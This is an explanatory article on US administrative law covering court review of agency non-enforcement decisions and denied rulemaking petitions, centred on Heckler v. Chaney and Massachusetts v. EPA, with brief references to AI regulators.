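# Court review of agency inaction and denied rulemaking petitions, and its use against AI regulators

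## What can people do when an agency does not act?

Most suits against United States federal agencies challenge something the agency did, such as issuing a rule or imposing a fine, but people can also ask a court to review an agency's failure or refusal to use its powers. Courts presume that they may not review a decision not to enforce the law against a particular party, a presumption the Supreme Court set out in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). They will review an agency's refusal to make a rule after someone has formally asked for one, though with great deference to the agency, as the Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Neither case involved artificial intelligence, but the same law would govern a complaint that a federal AI regulator had chosen not to act.

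Both doctrines rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Its text leaves many questions open, which judges have answered case by case. The legal scholar Biber calls the resulting case law on inaction incoherent but thinks the courts have mostly reached the right results (*The Importance of Resource Allocation in Administrative Law*, 2008).

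### Rules and enforcement

Under the APA, an agency is almost any federal authority other than Congress and the courts. The term covers cabinet departments and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets. An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it by statute. Many agencies can both make rules and enforce them, and the law on inaction depends heavily on which of these powers an agency has not used.

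The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement of "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. A rule typically applies to everyone in some class, such as all car makers. The definition also covers guidance documents and policy statements that bind nobody. Enforcement concerns a particular party and, usually, something that party has already done. Officials who suspect that a company has broken a statute or an existing rule investigate, and may then fine the company, revoke its licence or take it to court. A non-enforcement decision is a choice not to investigate or act against a particular party.

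To make a rule that binds the public, an agency normally goes through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating its legal authority and either the proposed terms or the issues involved. Since a 2023 amendment, the U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2023) section has also required the notice to link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. Interested people can then submit written data and arguments. After considering them, the agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. A substantive rule ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later.

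Agencies may skip notice and comment for guidance, for internal procedure, and where they find good cause to do so. A broader exception exempts whole subjects from section 553, the part of the APA that governs rulemaking. These subjects are military and foreign affairs functions, agency management and personnel, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. Section 553 also grants the right to petition for a rule, so the exception removes that right for these subjects.

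### The provisions in the order a petitioner meets them

Someone who wants a new rule starts with section 553(e), which gives any "interested person" the right to petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. Such a formal request is called a rulemaking petition. The requirements vary a good deal between agencies. According to *Petitions for Rulemaking*, a 2020 overview by the Congressional Research Service, the Food and Drug Administration requires four signed copies from certain petitioners, while the SEC asks for little more than the text of the proposed rule.

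Section 555(b) requires each agency to "conclude a matter presented to it" and to do so "within a reasonable time". Courts have repeatedly read this and neighbouring provisions to mean that an agency must at least respond to a rulemaking petition. The First Amendment right to petition, which a scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service described as "little more than the right to make a clamor", does not oblige the government to reply.

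Congress did not define a reasonable time. In *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2014), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that each agency commit itself to a stated period, such as 6, 12 or 18 months. The recommendation is not binding. Some statutes on particular subjects are stricter. The Endangered Species Act, for example, gives the Secretary of the Interior 90 days, where practicable, to make an initial finding on a petition to protect a species.

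If an agency denies a petition, 5 U.S.C. § 555(e) requires it to give the petitioner prompt notice and a "brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency may leave out the grounds only when it is affirming an earlier denial or when the denial explains itself. Agencies often fall short of even this modest standard. ACUS found that few agencies had official procedures for petitions and that some staff did not know their own agency's procedures. Some petitioners reported slow responses and minimal explanations that mostly avoided the substance of their petitions.

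A petitioner who goes to court can ask it to review "agency action". Section 551(13) defines that term to include the denial of a rule or of other relief, as well as a "failure to act".

Section 701(a)(2), however, rules out review where a decision is "committed to agency discretion by law", meaning that a court has no legal standard by which to judge the agency. Biber cites a dispute over milk subsidies that reached the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress had told the Secretary of Agriculture to distribute the money "in a manner determined by the Secretary", and the judges concluded that they had no standard for reviewing the Secretary's choice. The Supreme Court has placed most non-enforcement decisions under the same exception. Section 701(a)(1) separately bars review where another statute precludes it.

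Under Section 702, a person may sue if agency action causes them a legal wrong or harms them within the meaning of a relevant statute. The section also lifts the federal government's immunity from claims that seek something other than money damages, including claims that an official "failed to act". A petitioner can therefore ask for an order but not for compensation. The Constitution also requires standing, which means the plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court ruling could relieve.

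Unless another statute provides for review, Section 704 allows a court to hear a challenge only to "final agency action" for which the plaintiff has no other adequate remedy in court. A letter denying a petition normally counts as final, but a statement that officials are still studying the question normally does not.

Two court orders under section 706 matter most to a petitioner whose request an agency has denied or ignored. Under section 706(1), a court can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Under section 706(2)(A), it can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Courts have long applied this wording, and the official U.S. Code text of November 2026 keeps it. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the test under section 706(2)(A), a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant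 factors and gave a rational explanation.

As Biber points out, plaintiffs find it much harder to get an order under section 706(1) than under section 706(2)(A), though the two powers look equally strong in the statute's text. The Supreme Court confined section 706(1) in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) to a "discrete agency action" that the law requires the agency to take. Section 706(2)(A) has no such limit, and courts apply it even where the agency has broad discretion over whether to act.

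### Four kinds of inaction

People describe several different situations by complaining that an agency "did nothing". The legal position depends on which of them they are in.

| Situation | What has happened | What a court can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| The agency declines to enforce | Officials choose not to pursue a particular party | Nothing, unless a statute gives the court a standard to apply |
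| The agency refuses to make a rule | It denies a rulemaking petition | Examine the reasons under section 706(2)(A) |
| The agency does not answer | A petition sits undecided | Order an answer under section 706(1), if the delay is unreasonable |
| Nobody asked | No request and no decision exist | Nothing, unless a statute itself orders the agency to act |

Suppose portable heaters keep running when they tip over, and some start fires. Congress has given a federal agency the power to set safety standards for household appliances. The agency requires a warning label on every heater, but it has no rule requiring a switch that cuts the power when a heater falls, and nobody has asked it to adopt one. A tenants' association angry about the fires has nothing to challenge in court, because the agency has made no decision about switches and no statute requires it to make one.

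The association then files a petition, with figures from the fire service and draft wording for a rule, which the agency must resolve. If the agency declines in writing, the association can ask a court to review its reasons. If years pass without a reply, the association can ask a court to order one. If the association had instead asked the agency to fine one manufacturer for leaving off the warning label, that would have been a request for enforcement, and a court would very probably turn away a challenge to the agency's refusal. On the same facts, the chance of court review depends heavily on whether the association asks for a general standard or for action against a named company.

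A petition cannot expand an agency's statutory authority. If Congress never gave the agency power over heaters, the agency may deny the petition for that reason alone.

The boundaries between these situations are also less clear than the table suggests. In *Norton*, the Supreme Court distinguished a denial, an agency's act of "saying no to a request", from a failure to act, an omission without any formal refusal. Biber objects that nothing important should depend on whether an agency has sent a written refusal. He cites *Clouser v. Espy* (1994), in which miners challenged the Forest Service's refusal to let them drive to their claims. The court treated one refusal as action withheld, under section 706(1), and another as a decision reviewable under section 706(2). The only difference Biber could find was that one ban was temporary and the other permanent.

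His criticism has merit in principle, but a written denial is still useful to a petitioner because it contains the reasons a court will examine. A written denial is not always enough, however, since the prisoners in *Heckler* had one too and lost because they had asked for enforcement.

### Winning an explanation and winning a regulation

When a court reviews an agency's decision, it judges the agency on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), a dispute over the reorganisation of a holding company. It refused to uphold an SEC order whose stated grounds were legally unsound, even though the SEC might have made other findings that would have justified the order. Courts are more lenient with legislatures and lower courts. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out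 that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a lower court's judgment despite its faulty reasoning. An agency also cannot easily add new reasons later. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the government defended its decision to end DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation people who had come to the country as children. The Supreme Court declined to rely on additional reasons that a new Secretary had supplied nine months after the decision.

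An agency can therefore lose its case because of a weak denial letter, even if its lawyers later think of better arguments. But when a petitioner wins this way, the court usually orders a remand, returning the matter to the agency for a new decision or better reasons without dictating the result. The agency may then refuse again. After the 1943 ruling the SEC reconsidered, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it. More recently, a district court held that the government had not adequately explained its decision to end the "Remain in Mexico" immigration programme. While an appeal was pending, the government ended the programme a second time with a fuller explanation, and the Supreme Court, in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), accepted the second termination as a valid final action. In both disputes the agency had acted rather than refused to act,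 but an agency that has denied a petition has the same freedom on remand.

Petitioners who win in court may therefore still wait a long time for a regulation, or never get one. A court that finds unreasonable delay can order the agency to answer the petition, but the agency may say no. If the court finds the reasons for a denial inadequate, it can order the agency to reconsider. Even an agency that grants the petition must still go through notice and comment where the APA requires them, and the comments may change its mind. *Massachusetts v. EPA*, perhaps the best-known victory for petitioners, required the agency to decide or explain why it would not, but did not order it to regulate. A court can order an agency to issue a rule only when a statute requires one, and even then the agency normally decides what the rule will contain.

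How much a petitioner gains from an explanation depends on why the agency refused. If the agency has a lawful reason but expressed it badly, a remand may produce only a fuller explanation, after some delay. If its only reason is one that the statute does not allow, such as a mistaken belief that it lacks the power to act, it cannot rely on that reason after a remand and has to find a lawful one or start work on a rule.

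## Why do courts rarely review a decision not to enforce?

The leading case on non-enforcement decisions began when death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines are safe and effective enough to sell. Both states had recently adopted lethal injection, using drugs that the FDA had approved for medical purposes but not for executions. The prisoners argued that nobody had tested the drugs for this use and that untrained staff would probably administer them, so death might be slow and painful. They asked the FDA to put warnings on the labels, write to manufacturers and prison administrators, seize the drugs from state prisons, and recommend prosecuting anyone who knowingly supplied or bought them for executions.

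The FDA's commissioner refused, replying that the agency's jurisdiction over execution drugs was unclear and that the agency should not in any case interfere with this part of state criminal justice. The commissioner added that even with clear jurisdiction, the FDA would have relied on its "inherent discretion" not to act. It generally pursued unapproved uses of approved drugs only where it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

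The prisoners sued and lost in the district court, but won by a divided vote in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The majority held that the FDA had jurisdiction and that courts should presume they can review a refusal to enforce, as they do with other agency decisions. It took its standard from a 1972 policy statement in which the FDA said it was "obligated" to investigate unapproved uses that became widespread or endangered public health. It found the refusal irrational, partly because the FDA did regulate the drugs that vets use to euthanize animals.

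All nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to reverse. Justice Rehnquist (1985), in *Heckler v. Chaney*, wrote for eight of them.

### Why the Court presumed against review

The dispute was over the exception in section 701(a)(2) for decisions committed to agency discretion. The Supreme Court had earlier limited this exception to rare cases where a court has "no law to apply". Rehnquist agreed that it was narrow but concluded that it covered refusals to enforce.

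Rehnquist's fullest argument was that an agency is far better equipped than a court to decide which violations to pursue. An agency cannot pursue every technical violation, so before taking a case, officials have to ask whether a violation occurred, whether they would probably win, whether the case fits the agency's wider policies, and whether the money and staff would do more good elsewhere.

He added that an agency that declines to act does not usually use coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, which courts are often asked to protect. When an agency does act, judges have something definite to examine and can at least ask whether it exceeded its powers. He also compared a refusal to enforce with a prosecutor's decision not to indict. American courts have long left that decision to the executive branch, which the Constitution requires to see that the laws are "faithfully executed".

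Plaintiffs can overcome the presumption by showing that Congress gave the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. The prisoners could not show this, because the FDA's statute authorised investigations, seizures and injunctions but did not specify when officials had to use them. One section provided that violators "shall be imprisoned", but that wording is common in criminal statutes, and Rehnquist would not read it as an order to prosecute everyone. Another section excused the agency from reporting minor violations for prosecution, and the prisoners inferred a duty to report major ones. Rehnquist replied that the section applied only after the agency had established a violation. He gave no weight to the 1972 policy statement, which was vague, concerned doctors' use of drugs, and accompanied a rule that the FDA never adopted.

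The ruling did not cover refusals to make a rule. The district court had found that the prisoners were asking only for enforcement steps, and they did not dispute this on appeal.

### Marshall's alternative

Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose, but he would have decided the case by ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. The commissioner had given a reason, and the statute did not require the FDA to prosecute every violation. The alleged misbranding affected about 200 people, in a setting that the states already controlled closely. Under Marshall's approach, a court could have read the commissioner's letter and upheld the decision as reasonable.

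He objected that a presumption against review protects bad refusals along with good ones. Courts would turn plaintiffs away even if the agency's claim of limited resources were a sham, an official had acted out of spite, or the agency had ignored the request. He also doubted the comparison with prosecutors, since courts do hear claims of vindictive prosecution. A criminal case usually punishes past conduct on behalf of society in general, whereas people who ask a regulator to act often want to prevent an injury to a group that Congress meant to protect. One of his examples was a request to make a nuclear plant operate safely.

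Marshall also saw a problem with the exceptions the majority had left open. A court cannot tell whether an agency refused to enforce for a forbidden reason without examining its reasons, and doing so already begins a review of the decision. He predicted that later judges would read *Chaney* as a call for deference, but courts have generally continued to dismiss such suits without weighing the agency's reasons. The Supreme Court drew on the same tradition of enforcement discretion in *United States v. Texas* (2023), a case about standing.

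### Ways round the presumption

Plaintiffs have the best chance when a statute orders the agency to enforce in stated circumstances. The Supreme Court had already considered such a statute in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). Walter Bachowski lost a 1973 election for district director of the steelworkers' union and complained to the Secretary of Labor. Under a 1959 law on union elections, the Secretary "shall investigate" such a complaint and, on finding probable cause to believe that a violation occurred, "shall" sue. Investigators looked at 80 of the district's 190 local branches and found several violations. One branch of 249 members had skipped the vote for lack of money. The Secretary still decided that a suit was not warranted.

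Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, held that the Secretary had to give a statement of reasons. Judges needed one to review the decision, and Bachowski, who could not bring the election suit himself, deserved to know why the government would not. Brennan also thought that having to write reasons makes officials cover the relevant points. But he limited review, in all but rare cases, to whether the statement on its face showed a decision so irrational as to be arbitrary. Bachowski could not get a trial on the underlying facts. The Court also left open whether a judge could ever order the Secretary to sue, so Bachowski secured only an explanation, even though the statute was mandatory.

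A later group of death-row prisoners used the same route to beat the FDA, which had been letting state prison departments import sodium thiopental, an unapproved anaesthetic, for executions. In *Cook v. Food and Drug Administration*, the D.C. Circuit found clear statutory guidelines for the FDA to follow, according to Justia's summary, *Cook, et al. v. FDA, et al* (2013). The court held that it could review the import policy and that the policy was unlawful. RAPS's *FDA Loses Major Case Testing Its Enforcement Discretion* quotes the court as distinguishing *Chaney* because that case concerned discretion over whether to recommend prosecution, while Congress had used the word "shall" in the import statute. A few months later, the D.C. Circuit (2014) sent another dismissed suit back to the trial court for reconsideration in light of *Cook* and a new drug statute.

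Mandatory wording in a statute is the most dependable way to overcome the presumption against review, but the word "shall" is not enough by itself. The prisoners in *Chaney* relied on it and lost. The other routes have succeeded less often.

Rehnquist noted in a footnote that *Chaney* did not involve an agency that refused to act "solely" because it believed it had no power to do so, and he expressed no opinion on whether a court could review such a refusal. An agency can easily avoid that kind of review by also claiming discretion not to act. The FDA's commissioner did both in *Chaney*. He doubted the agency's jurisdiction but also claimed discretion, and that second ground made the refusal unreviewable. The best-known successful challenge to an agency's mistaken denial of its own power, *Massachusetts v. EPA*, concerned a refusal to make a rule rather than a refusal to enforce one.

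In the same footnote, the Court left open a claim of abdication, meaning that an agency has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it gives up its statutory responsibilities. Rehnquist's example was *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit ruled against federal officials who kept funding segregated schools and colleges. In *Dunlop*, the government itself had suggested that wider review might be justified if the Secretary announced an end to all enforcement of the election rules. Few agencies would make such an announcement, and abdication claims have rarely succeeded. *Adams*, decided twelve years before *Chaney*, remains the standard example.

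A plaintiff may also challenge a general enforcement policy that falls well short of abdication. In *Crowley Caribbean Transport v. Peña* (1994), the D.C. Circuit indicated that it could review a policy an agency had set out in a regulation or other general statement, but not a one-off refusal, even one that contained legal reasoning. The distinction makes some sense, because a general policy is more likely to rest on a reading of the statute than on the merits of one case. It is harder to judge how much the distinction helps plaintiffs in practice. The prisoners in *Cook* attacked a standing policy, but they also had a mandatory statute, which the court relied on.

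In a separate opinion in *Chaney*, Justice Brennan listed further situations in which the Court had not ruled out review. They included a refusal to enforce a regulation still in effect, a refusal that violated someone's constitutional rights, and a refusal made in exchange for a bribe.

### Reactors, cars and election spending

The presumption applies even where an agency invites the public to ask for enforcement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, lets anyone petition it to suspend or revoke a licence or take other action against an operator. One group challenged a utility's tests on the buildings meant to contain radioactive material at three reactors, and the commission denied its petition. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that section 701(a)(2) barred it from reviewing the denial, according to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *Arnow v. NRC* (1989). Four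 years earlier, Marshall had used nuclear safety to show why requests like this differ from a demand for prosecution.

Car owners have a stronger right to an answer. Congress let anyone petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate a suspected safety defect, and it required the agency to respond publicly. Under its own regulations, NHTSA must grant a petition if a "technical review" shows a "reasonable possibility" that it will issue the order requested. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the agency to reopen an investigation into Fords built between 1966 and 1979, and the agency refused.

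The D.C. Circuit reversed itself on this refusal. In 1987 a divided three-judge panel held that courts could examine both the agency's stated reasons and the technical evidence behind them. Judge Robert Bork dissented and then resigned. After a randomly chosen judge replaced him, the panel reheard the case, withdrew its first decision and ruled for the agency in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988).

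The new majority accepted that an agency can bind itself by regulation, and that a court may then hold it to its own standard. Plaintiffs can therefore look for "law to apply" in an agency's rules as well as in its statute. But the judges concluded that this regulation left NHTSA free to consider its budget, its priorities and its chances of winning in court, and gave courts no way to review how it weighed those factors.

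Chief Judge Wald dissented, with what seems to me the better of the argument on the facts.

She found that the agency had always relied on safety and possible remedies in its published decisions under the regulation, never on resources. It had denied this petition because it saw no new engineering evidence. In her view, a court could have checked that judgement without interfering in the agency's budget.

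Oddly, petitioners can therefore obtain public reasons for a denial that no court will review. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the Center later supported legislation to let courts review the substance of such denials under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

Congress went further for campaign finance by allowing anyone whose complaint the Federal Election Commission (FEC) dismisses to sue, and allowing a court to declare the dismissal "contrary to law". In 2018, in a case brought by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a divided D.C. Circuit panel held that it could not review a dismissal that rested on prosecutorial discretion, even though the statute appears to be the kind of instruction that should displace the presumption against review. In 2021 another divided panel applied the same rule where the commissioners had written a long legal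 analysis and added only a brief appeal to discretion at the end. These rulings are a less secure guide than *Chaney* because the full D.C. Circuit can overrule them and its judges have disagreed sharply about them. They also concern complaints against particular spenders, so they would not govern a rulemaking petition such as the one the FEC received on AI deepfakes.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

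Some decisions are hard to classify as either enforcement or rulemaking. In the 1950s the FDA approved adding antibiotics to animal feed to speed growth. By 1977 it had concluded that this use of penicillin and tetracyclines had not been shown to be safe, because it could breed resistant bacteria that infect people. As a first step towards withdrawing approval, it issued formal notices offering the manufacturers a hearing, but it never held the hearings. In 1999 and 2005, public interest groups petitioned the FDA to withdraw approval. In 2011 it denied both petitions and cancelled the 1977 notices, preferring a voluntary programme with the industry.

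The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and other groups won in the district court but lost, two to one, in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Under the statute, the FDA "shall" withdraw approval, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if it "finds" that a drug is not shown to be safe. The groups argued that the agency had made that finding in 1977 and so had to proceed. The majority read "finds" to refer to a finding made after a hearing, which left the FDA free to decide whether to begin the hearing process. It also upheld the denial of the petitions, accepting the agency's view that hearings would take years and that voluntary measures offered faster reductions.

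In his dissent from the Second Circuit (2014) ruling, Chief Judge Katzmann considered whether withdrawing a drug's approval counts as enforcement, which the majority had declined to decide. Withdrawal resembles enforcement because it sets the agency against a manufacturer and takes staff and money. But it also resembles rulemaking because it binds everyone who sells the drug and applies only to future sales, and the FDA would need separate proceedings to punish a seller who ignored it. Katzmann called the question close but thought the resemblance to rulemaking was strong enough to allow review. He would have struck down the denials because the FDA had never addressed whether these uses were safe.

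The FDA had argued that *Chaney* barred review altogether. Legal Planet's *FDA Discretion Big Ag and Animal Antibiotics* (2014), a post on an environmental law blog, counted that among three "decent" arguments for the agency. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, points out that the majority examined the FDA's reasons, and infers that the majority implicitly rejected the argument. The inference is reasonable, though the judges did not explicitly decide the point. Whether *Chaney* barred review made no difference to the outcome for the NRDC. It could matter to a later petitioner with stronger facts who asks an agency to revoke an approval and needs a court to examine the agency's reasons.

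### Is the presumption justified?

In *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, published the year of the decision, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1985) set out several legitimate grounds on which courts might still invalidate a failure to enforce the law or to issue regulations. His position challenges the idea that courts should chiefly protect companies from regulators, because the people a statute is meant to protect can lose just as much when an agency does nothing. Marshall had similarly answered Rehnquist's argument about coercion by observing that Congress created many agencies precisely because government inaction could be so harmful.

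Biber criticises the case law but offers the best defence of the presumption. He proposes that courts replace the distinction between action and inaction with a balance between an agency's need to decide how to spend its limited resources and judges' duty to uphold Congress's commands. Individual enforcement decisions would deserve special protection under this approach, because even the possibility of review would disrupt an agency's choices. Brennan had noted in *Chaney* that hundreds of agencies make such decisions every day. If each disappointed complainant could sue, officials would have to prepare a defence for every case they passed over, and the most litigious complainants would gain influence over the agency's priorities.

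Marshall answered that courts could protect those priorities by quickly upholding any refusal that rested on a genuine choice about resources. Whether such deference would be enough depends largely on how much the lawsuits would cost an agency even when it won. The cost could be serious for an agency with thousands of complaints and a small staff, and there Biber's defence is persuasive. That defence is much weaker in a case like *Dole*, where NHTSA had already reviewed the evidence and published reasons that did not mention resources.

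Biber would also have courts enforce explicit statutory duties even when this considerably reduces an agency's control over its resources. He argues that the people who benefit from regulation are already at a disadvantage in organising, monitoring officials and lobbying. If courts let agencies ignore clear commands, those people could lose in practice what they won in Congress.

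## What did Massachusetts v. EPA decide about refusing to make a rule?

In October 1999, nineteen private organisations, including Greenpeace USA, Public Citizen and several solar energy associations, petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the national pollution regulator. They wanted a rule under section 202 of the Clean Air Act to limit carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases from all new motor vehicles. They did not accuse any manufacturer of a violation, so their request had little in common with the prisoners' in *Chaney*.

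EPA's general counsel, Jonathan Cannon, wrote in 1998 that the agency had authority to regulate carbon dioxide, although it had not used it. His successor repeated that opinion to a congressional committee two weeks before the petition arrived. According to the opinions reproduced by FindLaw, EPA took fifteen months to invite public comments on the petition and then received more than 50,000 in five months.

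Meanwhile, the White House asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, which parts of climate science were most and least certain. The council reported in 2001 that human activity was causing greenhouse gases to accumulate and that temperatures were rising, but that a causal link between the two could not be "unequivocally established". EPA gave great weight to that phrase when it denied the petition in September 2003, almost four years after receiving it.

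EPA's main ground was that it lacked the power after all. It pointed out that Congress had declined to adopt binding limits on carbon dioxide in 1990 and had written a separate scheme for gases that damage the ozone layer. EPA also relied on *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that the FDA could not regulate tobacco under its general powers over drugs and devices. EPA added that the only practical way to cut a car's carbon dioxide emissions was to improve its mileage, a job Congress had given to the Department of Transportation. Finally, EPA argued that even if it had the power, using it "at this time" would be unwise.

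Twelve states and several cities joined the challenge in court, while ten other states sided with EPA. In the D.C. Circuit's *Massachusetts v. E.P.A.* (2005), Judge Randolph first considered whether EPA had taken an action the court could review. The Clean Air Act allows challenges to "final action" by EPA, and he took the meaning of "action" from section 551(13) of the APA, which includes the denial of a rule, so EPA's refusal qualified. A later general counsel's memorandum withdrawing Cannon's opinion did not qualify, because it only advised the administrator, who made the decision.

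Each of the three judges wrote an opinion. Judge Randolph assumed that EPA had the power to act, and held that the administrator could weigh the kind of policy considerations that legislators weigh, as well as the science. Judge Sentelle thought that nobody in the case had standing, but he accepted that he had lost on that point and voted for Randolph's outcome as the closest to the one he preferred. Judge Tatel dissented because he read the Act as giving EPA the power and found the agency's policy reasons inadequate. EPA won by two votes to one, although no judge adopted its main argument, that it lacked the power to act.

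### Why the Court agreed to review the refusal

The U.S. Supreme Court (2007) reversed by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, held that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas threatened its coast, and then explained why *Chaney* did not block the case. He accepted that an agency's discretion is "at its height" when it decides not to bring an enforcement action, but he found important differences between that decision and a refusal to make a rule. He took most of these differences from a 1987 D.C. Circuit ruling, *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng*.

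Agencies refuse to start rulemaking less often than they decline to enforce. Refusals to make rules are also more likely to depend on what a statute means, which judges are well placed to decide, than on the facts. An agency must explain such a refusal publicly, and Stevens cited section 555(e) of the APA for this requirement. The people asking for the vehicle rule also had an undoubted right to file their petition.

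Some of these differences are only matters of degree. In *Chaney*, the FDA also answered the prisoners in writing, and its letter also raised a question about the reach of a statute. The firmest distinction is probably that petition denials are relatively rare, because a court can review a handful of them each year without disrupting an agency's daily choices among cases, as some feared lawsuits would.

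Stevens described review of a petition denial as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". The Clean Air Act itself provides for that review, under a test with the same key words as section 706(2)(A) of the APA, so he did not need to rely on the APA for the power to conduct it. Petitioners whose statute has no such provision must rely on the APA directly. Stevens's reasons for distinguishing *Chaney* should still help them, because he drew them from the APA and general case law.

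### How section 202(a)(1) limits EPA's choice

Under section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, the EPA administrator "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for the emission of "any air pollutant" from new motor vehicles. The duty applies to emissions that, "in his judgment", cause or contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

EPA applies this wording in three steps. It first determines whether a substance is an air pollutant, which is a question of law. The administrator then judges whether emissions of it from new vehicles contribute to pollution that may endanger the public. If the administrator decides that they do, which lawyers call an endangerment finding, EPA must set standards.

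The administrator has discretion over the finding because the statute says "in his judgment", but must regulate once the finding is made because it says "shall". EPA keeps considerable latitude over the timing and content of the standards and their coordination with other agencies. The administrator's judgment has to concern pollution and its dangers, and Stevens wrote that the word "judgment" was not "a roving license to ignore the statutory text".

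The threshold for a finding is also fairly low. The 1970 version of the section covered pollution "which endangers" the public. Congress adopted the current wording in 1977 to endorse an appeals court ruling that EPA may have to prevent harm even when it is "less than certain" that the harm would otherwise occur.

The word "shall" also imposes a stricter requirement in section 202(a)(1) than in the criminal penalty that the prisoners relied on in *Chaney*. In section 202(a)(1), Congress used it to require rules and specified what would trigger that duty.

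Stevens concluded that greenhouse gases are air pollutants. The Act defines the term to include any physical or chemical substance that enters "the ambient air", and carbon dioxide plainly does. He gave no weight to later Congresses' failure to pass emission limits, because it was not evidence of what Congress had meant in 1970 and 1977.

Stevens also distinguished the tobacco case. Treating tobacco as a drug would have forced the FDA to ban it, whereas EPA would only limit emissions, and would have to allow for cost and the time needed to develop the technology. Congress had also passed a series of tobacco laws on the understanding that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, while EPA had never disclaimed authority over greenhouse gases before it denied this petition. On mileage standards, he thought two agencies could have overlapping duties without contradicting each other.

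EPA was therefore wrong that it lacked the power to regulate, and its denial could stand only on its alternative ground, that regulation would be unwise. The Court could review that ground, unlike the FDA's claim of discretion in *Chaney*.

### Why EPA's policy reasons failed

Stevens called EPA's explanation a "laundry list of reasons not to regulate". He wrote that the Court had "neither the expertise nor the authority" to evaluate those reasons as policy. He objected that they had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, the question Congress had given the administrator to decide.

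One of EPA's reasons for not regulating was that voluntary government programmes already provided an effective response to global warming. But having a programme to reduce emissions does not bear on whether the emissions are dangerous. If anything, it suggests that officials think they are. Stevens used this point elsewhere in the opinion, quoting Judge Tatel's observation that EPA would hardly bother with such efforts if it thought that reducing emissions would have no discernible effect.

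EPA had also argued that limits on American cars might make it harder for the President to persuade developing countries to cut their own emissions. Stevens held that the President's broad authority in foreign affairs does not extend to refusing to carry out domestic law. Congress had assigned international climate policy to the State Department, and EPA had not shown that it consulted the department before denying the petition.

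EPA also objected that regulating vehicles alone would be an inefficient, "piecemeal" way to address climate change, which has many sources. That may be a fair criticism of section 202(a)(1), but Congress wrote the section to cover vehicles. In discussing standing, Stevens wrote that agencies, like legislatures, do not usually solve enormous problems all at once.

Scientific uncertainty was EPA's most relevant reason, because it at least concerned the evidence. Stevens accepted that uncertainty could justify putting off a finding, but only if it was so profound that EPA could not make a reasoned judgment, in which case EPA "must say so". EPA's preference for waiting until some remaining doubts were resolved was irrelevant, because the statute required it to ask whether it had enough information to make a finding.

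A court can therefore apply a very deferential standard and still rule against an agency. The majority would have deferred to EPA's assessment of the climate evidence if EPA had made one, but it decided for itself which considerations the statute allowed.

The opinion leaves an agency several lawful ways to refuse. EPA could have determined that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, although this would have been hard to defend in 2003. EPA had acknowledged in its denial that human activity had greatly increased the concentration of these gases and that temperatures had risen. It could also have explained why the evidence was too uncertain for any reasoned judgment.

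Stevens also allowed EPA to give a "reasonable explanation" of why it "will not" exercise its discretion to decide the question, but he gave no example. Having too few staff to assess the science, or expecting a major study within months, would probably qualify, since he began his analysis by recognising that agencies must choose how to use limited resources. Unlike EPA's objections to the consequences of deciding, these reasons concern whether the agency can sensibly decide now.

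### Scalia's dissent

Justice Scalia, joined by the other three dissenters, asked what in the Act required the administrator to form a judgment whenever somebody filed a petition. He was willing to assume that EPA needed a reasonable basis for postponing a judgment. But he argued that the statute limits only what the administrator may consider when making the judgment, not the reasons for postponing it. He added that agencies regularly consider the effect on other government programmes and on foreign policy before they enter a new field, and ought to.

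This is a strong textual argument, and the majority answered it only in part. Stevens held that once EPA has responded to a petition, its reasons "must conform to the authorizing statute". That explains why a denial must relate to the Act, but he did not identify any words in section 202(a)(1) that govern delay. The best defence of the majority's rule is practical. If any policy concern could justify postponement, an administrator who believed that a pollutant was dangerous could indefinitely avoid the duty to regulate by declining to put that belief on record.

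Scalia also relied on *Chevron* (1984), under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so that part of the dissent would carry little weight today, though his point about the statute's silence does not depend on it.

He also argued that EPA had met the majority's own test. He quoted at length from the denial, in which EPA described natural variations in climate, the limits of computer models, and how little scientists understood about the effects on health. He said he could not imagine what more the Court wanted EPA to write.

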